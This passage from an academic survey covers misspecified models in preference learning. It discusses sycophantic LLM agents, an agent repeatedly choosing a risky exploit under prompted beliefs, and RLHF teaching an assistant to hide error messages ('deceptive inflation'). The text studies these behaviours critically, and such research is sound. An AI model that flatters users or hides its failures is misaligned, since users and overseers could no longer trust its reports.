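*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) introduces a broader concept because behaviour may never settle down. A set of actions is *self-justified* if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of actions in the same set. An action is *Berk-Nash rationalizable* if it belongs to the largest such set. Every action that a learner keeps returning to must be in this set, whether or not the learner's behaviour converges. For example, the set contains both of the monopolist's prices.

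In the sycophancy model, a user says something false, and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The agent aims for approval, but it considers only hypotheses in which these probabilities are θ and 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who usually approves of both.

If the agent agrees in a share π of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

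θ* = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

It prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5 and to correct when θ* is below 0.5. Leaving aside cases where a probability is exactly 0.5, this gives four outcomes:

| Approval rates | With the false model | With correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| p_S above 0.5, p_H below | agrees | agrees |
| p_H above 0.5, p_S below | corrects | corrects |
| both above 0.5 | either habit can persist | picks the answer with the higher rate |
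| both below 0.5 | neither habit is stable | picks the answer with the higher rate |

With correct beliefs, the agent is honest whenever p_H is higher than p_S, but with the false model it is guaranteed to be honest only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5.

Suppose users approve of 70% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees converges to θ* = 0.7. It expects users to approve of only 30% of corrections, so it keeps agreeing. Even if it corrects users one time in ten, θ* falls only to 0.64, and it still expects them to approve of just 36% of corrections, although they approve of 90%. It would have to correct users more than a third of the time before it expected them to approve of corrections more often than agreements.

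Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one that already knows both approval rates, which exaggerates the effect of the false model. An agent that estimated the two rates separately could also agree forever if it never tried corrections because it started with a low estimate of their approval rate. That agent would learn the true rates, though, if it corrected users one time in ten.

Their account of hallucination uses the same equations, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement. In their model of deception, the agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 10 and a risky exploit with a reward of 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. The exploit is worth trying only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can only imagine chances below 45% will keep trying the exploit however often it fails, and one that can only imagine chances above 45% will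 never try it. If the agent can imagine both, honesty can persist because an agent that never tries the exploit learns nothing about the risk. But a belief that the risk is low fits that lack of evidence equally well, so the exploit remains rationalizable.

### What the experiments can show about beliefs

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano.

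In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose "AGREE" or "CORRECT". It then received a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1, drawn at random with probability p_S or p_H. Its instructions were to maximize this score and to look at the history to see what earned it. The experiment covered 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 steps for each. At every step, the model could see only its ten most recent interactions.

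The results broadly matched the table. When only corrections usually earned a 1, the median rate of sycophancy was near zero for all six models. When only agreement usually earned a 1, the models almost always agreed. Results varied widely between runs when both usually earned a 1. The models switched answers most often when both usually earned a 0.

Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's built-in assumptions determine its long-run safety. But they infer the models' beliefs from the models' choices, and an agent with no beliefs about users could make similar choices. For example, an agent could repeat its last answer if it scored 1 and switch if it scored 0. If agreeing with the user and correcting the user each score 1 only 20% of the time, this agent switches on 80% of steps, and if both do so 80% of the time, it switches on 20%. If agreeing scores 1 only 20% of the time and correcting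 does so 80% of the time, it corrects the user on 80% of steps.

Unlike some of the models, this simple agent does not get stuck in one habit. But those models could have got stuck because of the ten-step history rather than a false model. Once a model has agreed ten times in a row, its history contains no evidence about corrections. If those agreements usually earned a 1, the history also gives little reason to try something else.

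A more distinctive prediction of the postulated belief is that each time agreement earns a 1, the model should expect less approval for a correction, even without new evidence about corrections. Researchers could test this by asking the model after every step how much approval it expects for agreement and for correction, but the estimates it reports might not be the ones that guide its choices.

The deception experiment is even weaker evidence of what models believe on their own, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. One prompt described the model as a "Red Team hacker" who thinks the risk of getting caught is below 10% and rarely updates this belief, even after failures. With this prompt, the models chose the exploit almost every time, even when the true risk approached 100%. Another prompt described a "cautious Security Researcher" who puts the risk above 90%. With that prompt, the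 models almost never chose the exploit, even when there was no risk. Following instructions would explain both results. The cautious prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, so it changed the model's goal along with its belief.

A third prompt told models to estimate the risk from experience but keep their estimates between 10% and 60%. These models tried the exploit less often as the true risk rose, but many still sometimes tried it when the risk was well above 45%.

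The experiments therefore show that a prompt can make a model's behaviour insensitive to evidence, but not that models have the false beliefs described in the theory before being prompted, or that such beliefs cause sycophancy in ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues propose designing agents that cannot form dangerously optimistic beliefs, for instance by setting a minimum on the estimated risk of getting caught. How well this works depends on the stakes. If a successful exploit earned a reward of 2,000 instead of 100, it would be worth trying at any risk below about 95%. An agent whose risk estimates could fall anywhere from 90% to 100% might then try it.

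### Players who doubt their own models

The players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium never suspect that all their hypotheses are false. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who do. Each player has a set of models that they can defend but do not fully trust. To judge an action under one of these models, q, the player also considers other distributions p:

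value of the action under q = min over p of [ expected payoff under p + c(p, q) ]

The penalty c(p, q) is zero when p equals q and otherwise reflects how implausible p is. A player who sets very high penalties trusts q almost completely, while one who sets low penalties worries about distributions very different from q. The player combines the values from all the models, for example by taking the lowest. In equilibrium, each player's action has the highest combined value, and nothing the player observes contradicts the models in the set.

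Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of possible equilibria. Greater caution does not consistently shrink it, and can stop a player from choosing the best action even when their beliefs about the other players are correct.

In the office example, doubt can keep the human from seeing the evidence that would resolve it. Suppose θ = 0.52, and the human's best guess, that a mixed run makes 50 of each, is right. She has often seen the robot make 90 paperclips but has never seen a mixed run, and she worries that it might make as few as 40 of each. If she judges each option by its worst case, making one of each is worth 41 to her and making two paperclips is worth 47.84. She therefore makes two paperclips, although one of each would have earned 51, and she still doesn't see a mixed run. The robot assumes that she trusts the figure of 50, so it infers that θ is above 0.554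 and rules out the true value.

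## When the person and the robot believe different things about the world

The office robot ruled out the truth because it assumed that the human trusted its figure of 50. A robot that assumes shared beliefs treats a person's mistakes about the world as evidence of what they want, and it becomes more confident the longer it watches.

### Two doors

A canteen keeps tea behind its left-hand door and coffee behind its right-hand door. Every morning Ben goes to one of the doors and collects a lidded cup for his boss, who never comments on it. With probability 0.9 he picks the door he believes has the drink he wants, and otherwise he picks the other by accident. He goes to the right-hand door ten mornings in a row.

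Suppose a robot knows where the drinks are and assumes that Ben does too. Under that assumption, each trip to the right is nine times as likely if he wants coffee as if he wants tea. If the robot starts from even odds, then after ten such trips it favours coffee by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

Now suppose the robot allows a 20% chance that Ben has the doors swapped in his head. He would keep this belief, because he never sees what is in the cup. The robot then has four explanations to compare:

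| Explanation | Before any trips | Chance of going right | After ten trips right |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants coffee, knows the doors | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| wants coffee, has them swapped | 10% | 10% | almost 0% |
| wants tea, knows the doors | 40% | 10% | almost 0% |
| wants tea, has them swapped | 10% | 90% | 20% |

The robot is 74% sure the person wants coffee after one trip and 79% sure after two, but its confidence never passes 80%. Someone who wants coffee and knows the doors behaves exactly like someone who wants tea and has the doors mixed up. Every trip supports both explanations equally, so the odds between them stay at 4 to 1. This is a case of partial identifiability, and the robot's prior sets the limit on its confidence. If the robot had started with a 40% chance that the person had the doors mixed up, the limit would be 60%.

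This happens only because the false belief lasts. If Ben were instead confused on a random 20% of mornings, he would go right 74% of the time if he wanted coffee and 26% of the time if he wanted tea. Ten trips to the right would then give odds of about 35,000 to 1 for coffee.

To learn more, the robot needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose the canteen installs glass doors, so Ben can see the drinks. If he still goes right, the robot's confidence that he wants coffee rises from 80% to 97%. If he goes left, the robot becomes 69% sure that he wants tea, and a second trip to the left raises this to 95%. Telling Ben where the drinks are would work just as well, if he believes it. The robot could also ask him which drink he wants, or what he thinks is behind the right-hand door. Asking which door he wants would be useless, because he would give the same answer under both explanations.

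A robot that assumes the person shares its beliefs has almost no reason to ask. If the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, a reliable answer is worth 0.2 to a robot that is 80% sure, but less than a billionth to one whose odds have reached 3.5 billion to 1.

### Evidence that beliefs change feedback

Shaheen and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates, to test whether people's beliefs about dynamics affect their feedback. Each participant helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Some read that the ground was stable, and the others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Nobody saw the elf move, so nothing could correct what they had read. Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it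 plan again.

Everyone had the same goal, but people who had read that the ground was stable favoured routes closer to the holes than the other group did. The part of this effect due to their beliefs about the danger was about 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on maps that looked icy (0.15 to 0.55). A robot that assumed shared beliefs would conclude that the two groups wanted different things. The effect did not detectably depend on the kind of feedback in the trial, so collecting corrections instead of comparisons would probably not avoid the problem.

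The instructions also had an effect that the danger ratings did not explain, 0.48 standard deviations on the grassy maps and 0.66 on the icy ones. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the trial shows that false beliefs can change feedback but not how often people have them.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

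On a morning when the robot knows that Ben has been told to fetch tea, his choice of door is evidence about his beliefs. If he goes right, the probability that he has the doors swapped rises from 20% to 69%. If he goes right again on another such morning, it rises to 95%. Reddy and colleagues developed a general method for inferring beliefs in this way.

The robot first watches a person do training tasks whose rewards it knows. It assumes that the person is noisily rational and that their Q is calculated from their own model of the dynamics, Tᴴ, so any guess at Tᴴ gives a probability for every action. The algorithm looks for the Tᴴ that makes the person's choices most likely. The robot can use this Tᴴ to work out what the person wants in new tasks.

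The robot needs to see the person perform more than one task to infer Tᴴ, the person's model of how actions change the world. If the person only ever heads for one target, the robot can explain any action by supposing that the person expects that action to lead straight there. With several targets, the robot has to find a single Tᴴ that explains the person's behaviour for all of them.

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares and confused the four direction controls with one another. With 1,000 demonstrations per training task, the algorithm learned these beliefs accurately, and it did better with more tasks. It did worse when users confused the controls differently in different squares. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed that their beliefs were correct, but succeeded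 when it used the estimated beliefs. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards together, without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than the standard algorithm with the estimated beliefs.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, spread over nine landing sites. Without help, they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, the system worked out where a player would expect each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there.

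With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which let them steady the craft.

It is less clear that the players had false beliefs about the game's speed. Someone who knew the true speed but could not react in time might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model because the real one demands too much computation. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. The study did not compare the help with simply slowing the craft down.

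### Inferring beliefs and goals together

A robot in someone's home may never be certain what that person is trying to do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) treats the person's beliefs as another unknown. Its model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, noise and susceptibility to temptation, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

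In one example, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. Perhaps they wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or perhaps they were avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route. The model keeps both possibilities, and what it infers about the person's preferences depends on what they believed. The detour suggests that they like noodles if they were sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of that if they knew it was closed.

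Evans and colleagues also asked 40 people to explain this walk and sorted the answers into a few types. The model could represent four of these types, and its three most plausible matched the people's. This is modest support because the list was short and the walker was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against.

Gong and Zhang infer people's beliefs and rewards from their ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that a person works out how the robot should act, given the person's own goals and beliefs, and rates behaviour higher the closer it comes to this. In a simulation where the person had "up" and "down" reversed, the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones was 12.2. When the same method assumed that the person's beliefs were correct, the distance was 26.7, and the learned rewards moved in the opposite direction from the true ones.

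The researchers then ran a study with a simulated robot that fetches coffee in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Twelve participants rated a humanoid robot and twelve rated a non-humanoid mobile robot. On a five-point scale, participants rated the humanoid's risk of spilling while using the umbrella at 3.58 on average and the mobile robot's at 2.92, although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. Participants also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

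The joint method correctly inferred both differences from the ratings of the robots' behaviour. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. But the groups were small, and this test checks only whether the method got the direction of the difference between their averages right, not whether its inferences about each individual were accurate.

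Joint inference does not remove the ambiguity in Ben's case, where it would still stop at 80%. It can do better when people face many different situations, because fewer combinations of beliefs and goals explain everything they do. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations may still fit, in which case the result depends on the prior. They also discuss Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that no one can infer preferences from behaviour without assuming something about how people turn preferences into actions. Gong and Zhang reply that their method makes such an assumption by fixing how goals and beliefs produce ratings. The method therefore depends on that assumption being roughly right.

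### Missing information, impossible actions and long plans

A robot that allows for false beliefs can still misunderstand a person's situation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that people sometimes know more than the robot thinks they do, like the clinicians whose hospital records were incomplete. Even when the robot suspects a false belief, several explanations may fit the person's behavior. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may wrongly believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. Each explanation implies something different about what the person wants.

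The robot can also be wrong about which actions are possible, as in the case of Ana's locked hallway door. It can also be hard to tell whether a movement is a chosen action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels the pilot's blow as a choice is already treating it as evidence about the pilot's values.

Long plans make small errors more serious. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. The false hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. Suppose it gives the boring task a probability of 99.9% each day, which leaves 0.1% for what the person does on the last day. A hypothesis that has the right goal but is vague about the details might give 90% to what the person does each day. Bayes' rule would then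 favour the false hypothesis by about 34 to 1. It would favour the hypothesis with the right goal only if that hypothesis gave an average of about 93% or more.

Companies often have short records of many people instead of long records of a few, so they may never see day 100. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible. One clip shows the robot taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps along an ordinary route. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly think that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A robot that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes that the person knows this too, will infer that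 there is something valuable on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

score = reward earned during the clip + V(final state)

V is the future reward that the person expects from the final state, whether or not they are right. The robot estimates both V and the reward earned during each clip from the person's choices. If two clips end in the same state, V is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the reward earned during the clips. The person's false hope about the left edge is part of V, which the robot can ignore when it plans. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the person's goals under certain conditions, including that the person expects the effects of each clip to fade with time. The method also relies on the person seeing correctly what happens in the clip.

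### People who see only part of what an AI does

People sometimes misperceive what a robot is doing. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as though the hand was holding it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward to people's choices and then trains an AI to earn it. In one example, an AI assistant is supposed to install software, and the user judges its work from a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log contains nothing about the installation, the user does not know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

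Suppose the user thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure 20% of the time and no attempt 80% of the time. With rewards chosen for illustration, the outcomes are:

| Outcome | What the log contains | True value | Value to the user, judging by the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | a success message | 10 | 10 |
| failure, error shown | an error message | −4 | −4 |
| failure, error hidden | nothing | −6 | −1.2 |
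| no attempt | nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors gets an average reward of 3. One that hides them gets only 2, but appears to the user to get 4.4. RLHF rewards what the user sees, so it teaches the assistant to hide errors. The user could prevent this by assuming that more than two-thirds of empty logs hide a failure, because showing errors would then look better.

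Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The AI looks better than the best policy would because it makes the person overestimate its work more. If the person is too suspicious, the opposite problem can occur, *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up real value to stop the person from underestimating its work. For example, it may produce a long log that the user does not want, to prove that it installed something. Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the preferred policy shows at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the person.

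Telling the learning algorithm what the user believes helps, but does not always solve the problem. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Suppose a user who sees a success message thinks these two cases are equally likely. The user's choices then fit a reward of 10 in both cases, but they fit equally well with a reward of 20 when the assistant was set to hide errors and 0 when it was not. An assistant that learns the second set of rewards will still hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

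Lang and colleagues tested four cases with simulated users. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that was given the users' beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback did not determine the reward. They also prove that, when the feedback does determine the reward, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

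A person watching a complex AI will not form a belief about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. They assume that a person's rating is the sum of the features the person thinks are present, each weighted by how much the person likes it.

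In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. Only one has a vulnerability, and the evaluator misses it, so they think all four are free of vulnerabilities. Their ratings therefore contain no information about how they feel about vulnerabilities, and an AI could fit the ratings perfectly while learning to value vulnerabilities.

Having the evaluator rate one more program fixes this. Suppose they give 2 to the program whose vulnerability they missed, which they think is valid and has no other notable features. They then give −7 to another valid program, where they do spot a vulnerability. To the evaluator, the two programs differ only in the vulnerability, so it must be worth −9 to them. The AI can then infer that they would have given the first program −7 if they had noticed its vulnerability.

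More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the values of all possible behaviour if the true features of that behaviour can be expressed as combinations of the features the evaluator perceived in the examples. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the AI knows what they believed about each example. Nobody is likely to know this exactly, but Lang and Forré also show that a more flexible model of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough. It must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and the ratings must still determine the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

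### Which beliefs to interpret with and which to act on

The Lunar Lander system used the players' beliefs to interpret their key presses and the real dynamics to choose its actions. Ben's case shows why these two tasks need different beliefs. Suppose he wants tea, which is behind the left door, but he thinks it is behind the right door and goes there. The robot knows where the drinks are and has to fetch his drink the next morning. It needs Ben's belief to infer that he wants tea, and its own to find the tea.

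| Interprets Ben using | Acts using | Thinks he wants | Goes | Brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own beliefs | its own beliefs | coffee | right | coffee |
| Ben's beliefs | Ben's beliefs | tea | right | coffee |
| Ben's beliefs | its own beliefs | tea | left | tea |
| its own beliefs | Ben's beliefs | coffee | left | tea |

Only the third robot both understands Ben and brings him tea. The fourth also brings tea, but only because two mistakes cancel out.

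Now suppose that Ben is right about what is behind each door and the robot has the doors swapped. Ben wants tea and goes left. If the robot assumes that he shares its belief, it concludes that he wants coffee, looks for coffee behind the left door and brings him tea. Its two mistakes cancel out here, but if it had to order for him from a menu, it would order coffee. If the robot knows what Ben believes, it correctly concludes that he wants tea but does worse, because it looks for tea behind the right door and brings him coffee.

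Understanding Ana better would not protect her rug either. If the robot knows that she expects to spill one cup in ten, it can learn from her trips through the hallway that she minds stains. But it will still carry her coffee straight across the rug because it thinks the rug is safe.

A robot should therefore interpret people according to their beliefs and act on its own best estimate of how the world works, but it should use their beliefs as evidence when it forms that estimate. Suppose the robot has learned that Ben wants tea and thinks it is on the left, while its own map puts tea on the right. One of them must be wrong. If such maps are wrong 10% of the time and people like Ben are wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that the robot is the one in error is

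(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If the robot has to choose a door, it should trust its map. But if Ben drank the tea himself every morning, he would probably have noticed a mistake. If people in that position are wrong only 2% of the time, the chance that the robot is in error rises to 84%, and it should go left. The methods of Reddy and colleagues and of Gong and Zhang don't consider whether the robot is in error, because both assume that its model of the real dynamics is correct.

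*Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proves that in certain network games, even arbitrarily small differences between the players' models can make the actual costs exceed the expected ones by any amount. The result does not apply directly to a CIRL game, because each player in those network games minimizes its own cost, while the players in a CIRL game share a reward.

Gong and Zhang suggest that a robot could tell people about their mistaken beliefs. This would help Ben if the robot were right, but if it were wrong and Ben believed it, he would start going to the wrong door too, and the robot would take this as a sign that he had understood. It would be safer for the robot to ask Ben what he thinks is behind each door and why, or to open one and look.

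## How far a wrong model distorts the inferred reward

A robot can correct some of its errors about people and the world by asking questions and opening doors, but not all of them. If small errors in its model led only to small errors in the inferred reward, designers could accept a few small errors and keep improving the model. Two groups of researchers have studied whether this is true, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that even the slightest error can ruin the inference, while the other found that inferences steadily improve as models do.

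### When two rewards count as the same

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person really acts according to one such function, g, and the robot assumes another, f. If the person's true reward is R*, the robot sees the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, it settles on a reward R̂ that would have produced the same policy under its own assumptions:

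f(R̂) = g(R*)

Both functions have a transition function and a discount factor built in, so a robot that is wrong about either has the wrong f.

The robot only needs to find a reward that is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. By the weaker one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. By the stronger one, they must also rank all other policies in the same order. Suppose one person likes tea best, then coffee, then water, while another likes tea best, then water, then coffee. Their rewards are equivalent only by the weaker standard, and the difference matters when tea is unavailable.

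The model f is *robust* to g if every R̂ that satisfies the equation is equivalent to R*. The full definition also requires that inference with f gives a reward equivalent to R* when f is correct, and that the person never follows a policy that f rules out.

By the weaker standard, the noisily rational model is fairly robust. It finds the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best actions more often than the others, even if their mistakes don't follow the assumed formula. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong β, which rescales the reward without changing the ranking. This assumes the robot knows the policy exactly; when data are scarce, a wrong β can still make it overconfident. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behaviour, as the learner measures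 it, grows with the square of the mismatch in β. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

None of these models is robust to a wrong transition function, or to a wrong discount factor unless actions don't affect the next state. In their longer article on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate show that the result for transition functions holds for every model in which the person's policy depends on the reward only through Q.

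### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a person can take a gamble with two possible outcomes or choose a safe option worth 0. The robot thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. It infers from how often the person takes the gamble that the gamble is worth 1 to them. The two rewards must then average 1, but the robot can't determine each one separately. The person's choices would be explained if the first outcome were worth 11 and the second −9, or the reverse.

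| Rewards of the two outcomes | Average at 50/50 | Average at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and −9 | 1 | 9 |
| −9 and 11 | 1 | −7 |

Now suppose the real odds are 90/10 and the person knew this all along, so the gamble is worth 1 to them. While the robot still believes in even odds, both pairs of rewards lead it to take the gamble, which is the right choice. If someone then corrects its belief about the odds without repeating the inference, a robot that has learned the second pair values the gamble at −7 and refuses it, so the correction makes its choice worse.

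Skalse and Abate use the term *S′-redistribution* for moving reward between an action's possible next states (S′) while keeping every action's expected reward the same under a given transition function. Under a different transition function, the same change usually alters the expected reward of at least one action.

A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. In Ana's kitchen, γ was 0.8. Suppose the robot considers a reward that adds 24 for stepping into the hallway and subtracts 30 for stepping out of it. The penalty comes one step later, so it counts as 0.8 × 30 = 24 and the two changes cancel. The robot therefore can't tell from Ana's choice of route whether they are part of her reward. This kind of change is known as *potential shaping*. At γ = 0.9, the penalty counts as 27, so the changes lower the value of going round by 3. If θ = 20, going round is worth 9 without them and 6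 with them, while crossing is worth 7, so the changes make crossing the best route.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Redistribution depends on the transition function T, and potential shaping depends on the discount factor γ. A robot that is wrong about T or γ will therefore treat some rewards as interchangeable when they are not.

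Part of this problem remains even if the robot's model is correct. If the robot learns a reward in one building and then moves to another with different dynamics, rewards that were interchangeable in the first building may not be interchangeable in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward learned under one transition function will have the right optimal policies under another.

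### Measuring the distance between rewards

The 2023 results cannot tell a small error from a large one, because they count two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate expected that if T was nearly right, the inferred reward would lead to nearly the right policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, tested this idea with a measure called the STARC distance, which they compute in three steps:

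1. Treat each reward as a list of numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Use redistribution and shaping to make this list as short as possible, in the sense of the length of a vector.
2. Rescale the result to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that a robot optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other. A large distance means that the loss is large for some policies.

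Their theorem about dynamics covers every behavioural model that redistribution does not affect, which includes all the standard ones. If the robot's transition function differs at all from the one behind the person's behaviour, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This holds whichever transition function one uses to measure the distance. A similar theorem covers the discount factor.

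Skalse and Abate's formula gives a distance of about 0.71 for rewards at right angles, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards. A better comparison for 0.5 is a robot that has learned nothing and considers all policies equally good, because its reward is exactly 0.5 from any reward that distinguishes between policies. The worst-case guarantee with a slightly wrong T is therefore no better than for a robot that has learned nothing.

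Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid. When the ground is slippery, a robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 3 for moving straight right, −3 for moving straight left and 0 for everything else. Another gives −3 for moving straight right and 3 for either diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both rewards give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On dry ground, where every step goes as intended, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. The distance between the two rewards is 0 on slippery ground and 1 on dry ground.

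The theorem covers tiny differences as well as large ones like that between slippery and dry ground. In the gamble, changing the odds shifts the average value by the change in probability times the gap between the two outcomes. If the worse outcome really has a 51% chance instead of 50%, outcomes worth −9 and 11 average 0.8, so the gamble is still better than the safe option. But outcomes worth −99 and 101, which also average 1 at even odds, now average −1. A one-percentage-point error reverses the choice only if the outcomes differ by more than 100.

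Capping the size of rewards does not remove such cases, because the STARC distance does not depend on scale. If every reward is divided by 100, the outcomes are −0.99 and 1.01, and the average still changes sign, from 0.01 to −0.01. A small error in T is dangerous when the outcomes are far apart but the choice is nearly balanced, as it could be for someone deciding whether to have a risky operation.

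The theorem covers every reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and a single bad pair of true and inferred rewards rules out a guarantee. It does not give the probability of such a pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest asking instead whether the inferred reward is close to the true one with high probability.

They also prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, small changes in the observed policy can correspond to large changes in the reward. At β = 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not prevent this, because adding a lot of shaping makes a reward bigger without changing how it ranks policies.

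### A bound on the average error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative theorem. When actions can vary continuously, they show that for any dataset and any model the robot assumes, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error in θ more than half the largest possible.

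In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 prefer high numbers, and those with θ near 0 prefer low ones. One person with θ near 0 also has an unusual preference for a very narrow range around a particular high number. They rarely choose from this range because it is so narrow, so their overall behaviour is close to what the robot expects. But if the robot sees only one choice, and it falls in that range, the robot infers that θ is near 1.

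Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the data, and the data are unrepresentative of what that person does. They then prove a positive result:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, which may be a vector, and θ̂ is the robot's estimate. D is the KL divergence from the person's real behaviour to the robot's predictions for someone with reward θ*, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the person's actions depends on θ.

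The theorem's two main conditions are that exactly one value of θ fits the data best and that the policies are *strongly log-concave*. Strong log-concavity means that a graph of any action's log-probability against θ curves downwards everywhere, by at least c. For example, if increasing the reward for chocolate makes someone switch from vanilla to chocolate, increasing it further should not make them switch back.

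With unlimited data, the reasoning behind the bound is short:

1. The robot chooses θ̂ because it predicts the person's actions at least as well as θ* does.
2. The improvement in average log-likelihood can't be more than D, because even the person's true action probabilities would do only D better than the robot's model with θ*.
3. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̂ to θ* lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
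4. So (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most D, which gives the bound.

The bound is on the squared error, so halving the largest possible error in θ requires cutting D to a quarter.

In Ana's kitchen, suppose θ is really 10 and the robot knows only that it lies between 0 and 20. Ana thinks crossing the rug spills the coffee 12% of the time, but the robot thinks it does so 10% of the time and assumes she agrees. At β = 1, Ana goes round about 60% of the time. The robot's model predicts that rate only if θ = 14. Here D is about 0.020 and c is about 0.0020, so the theorem bounds the error at about 4.5, and the actual error is 4.

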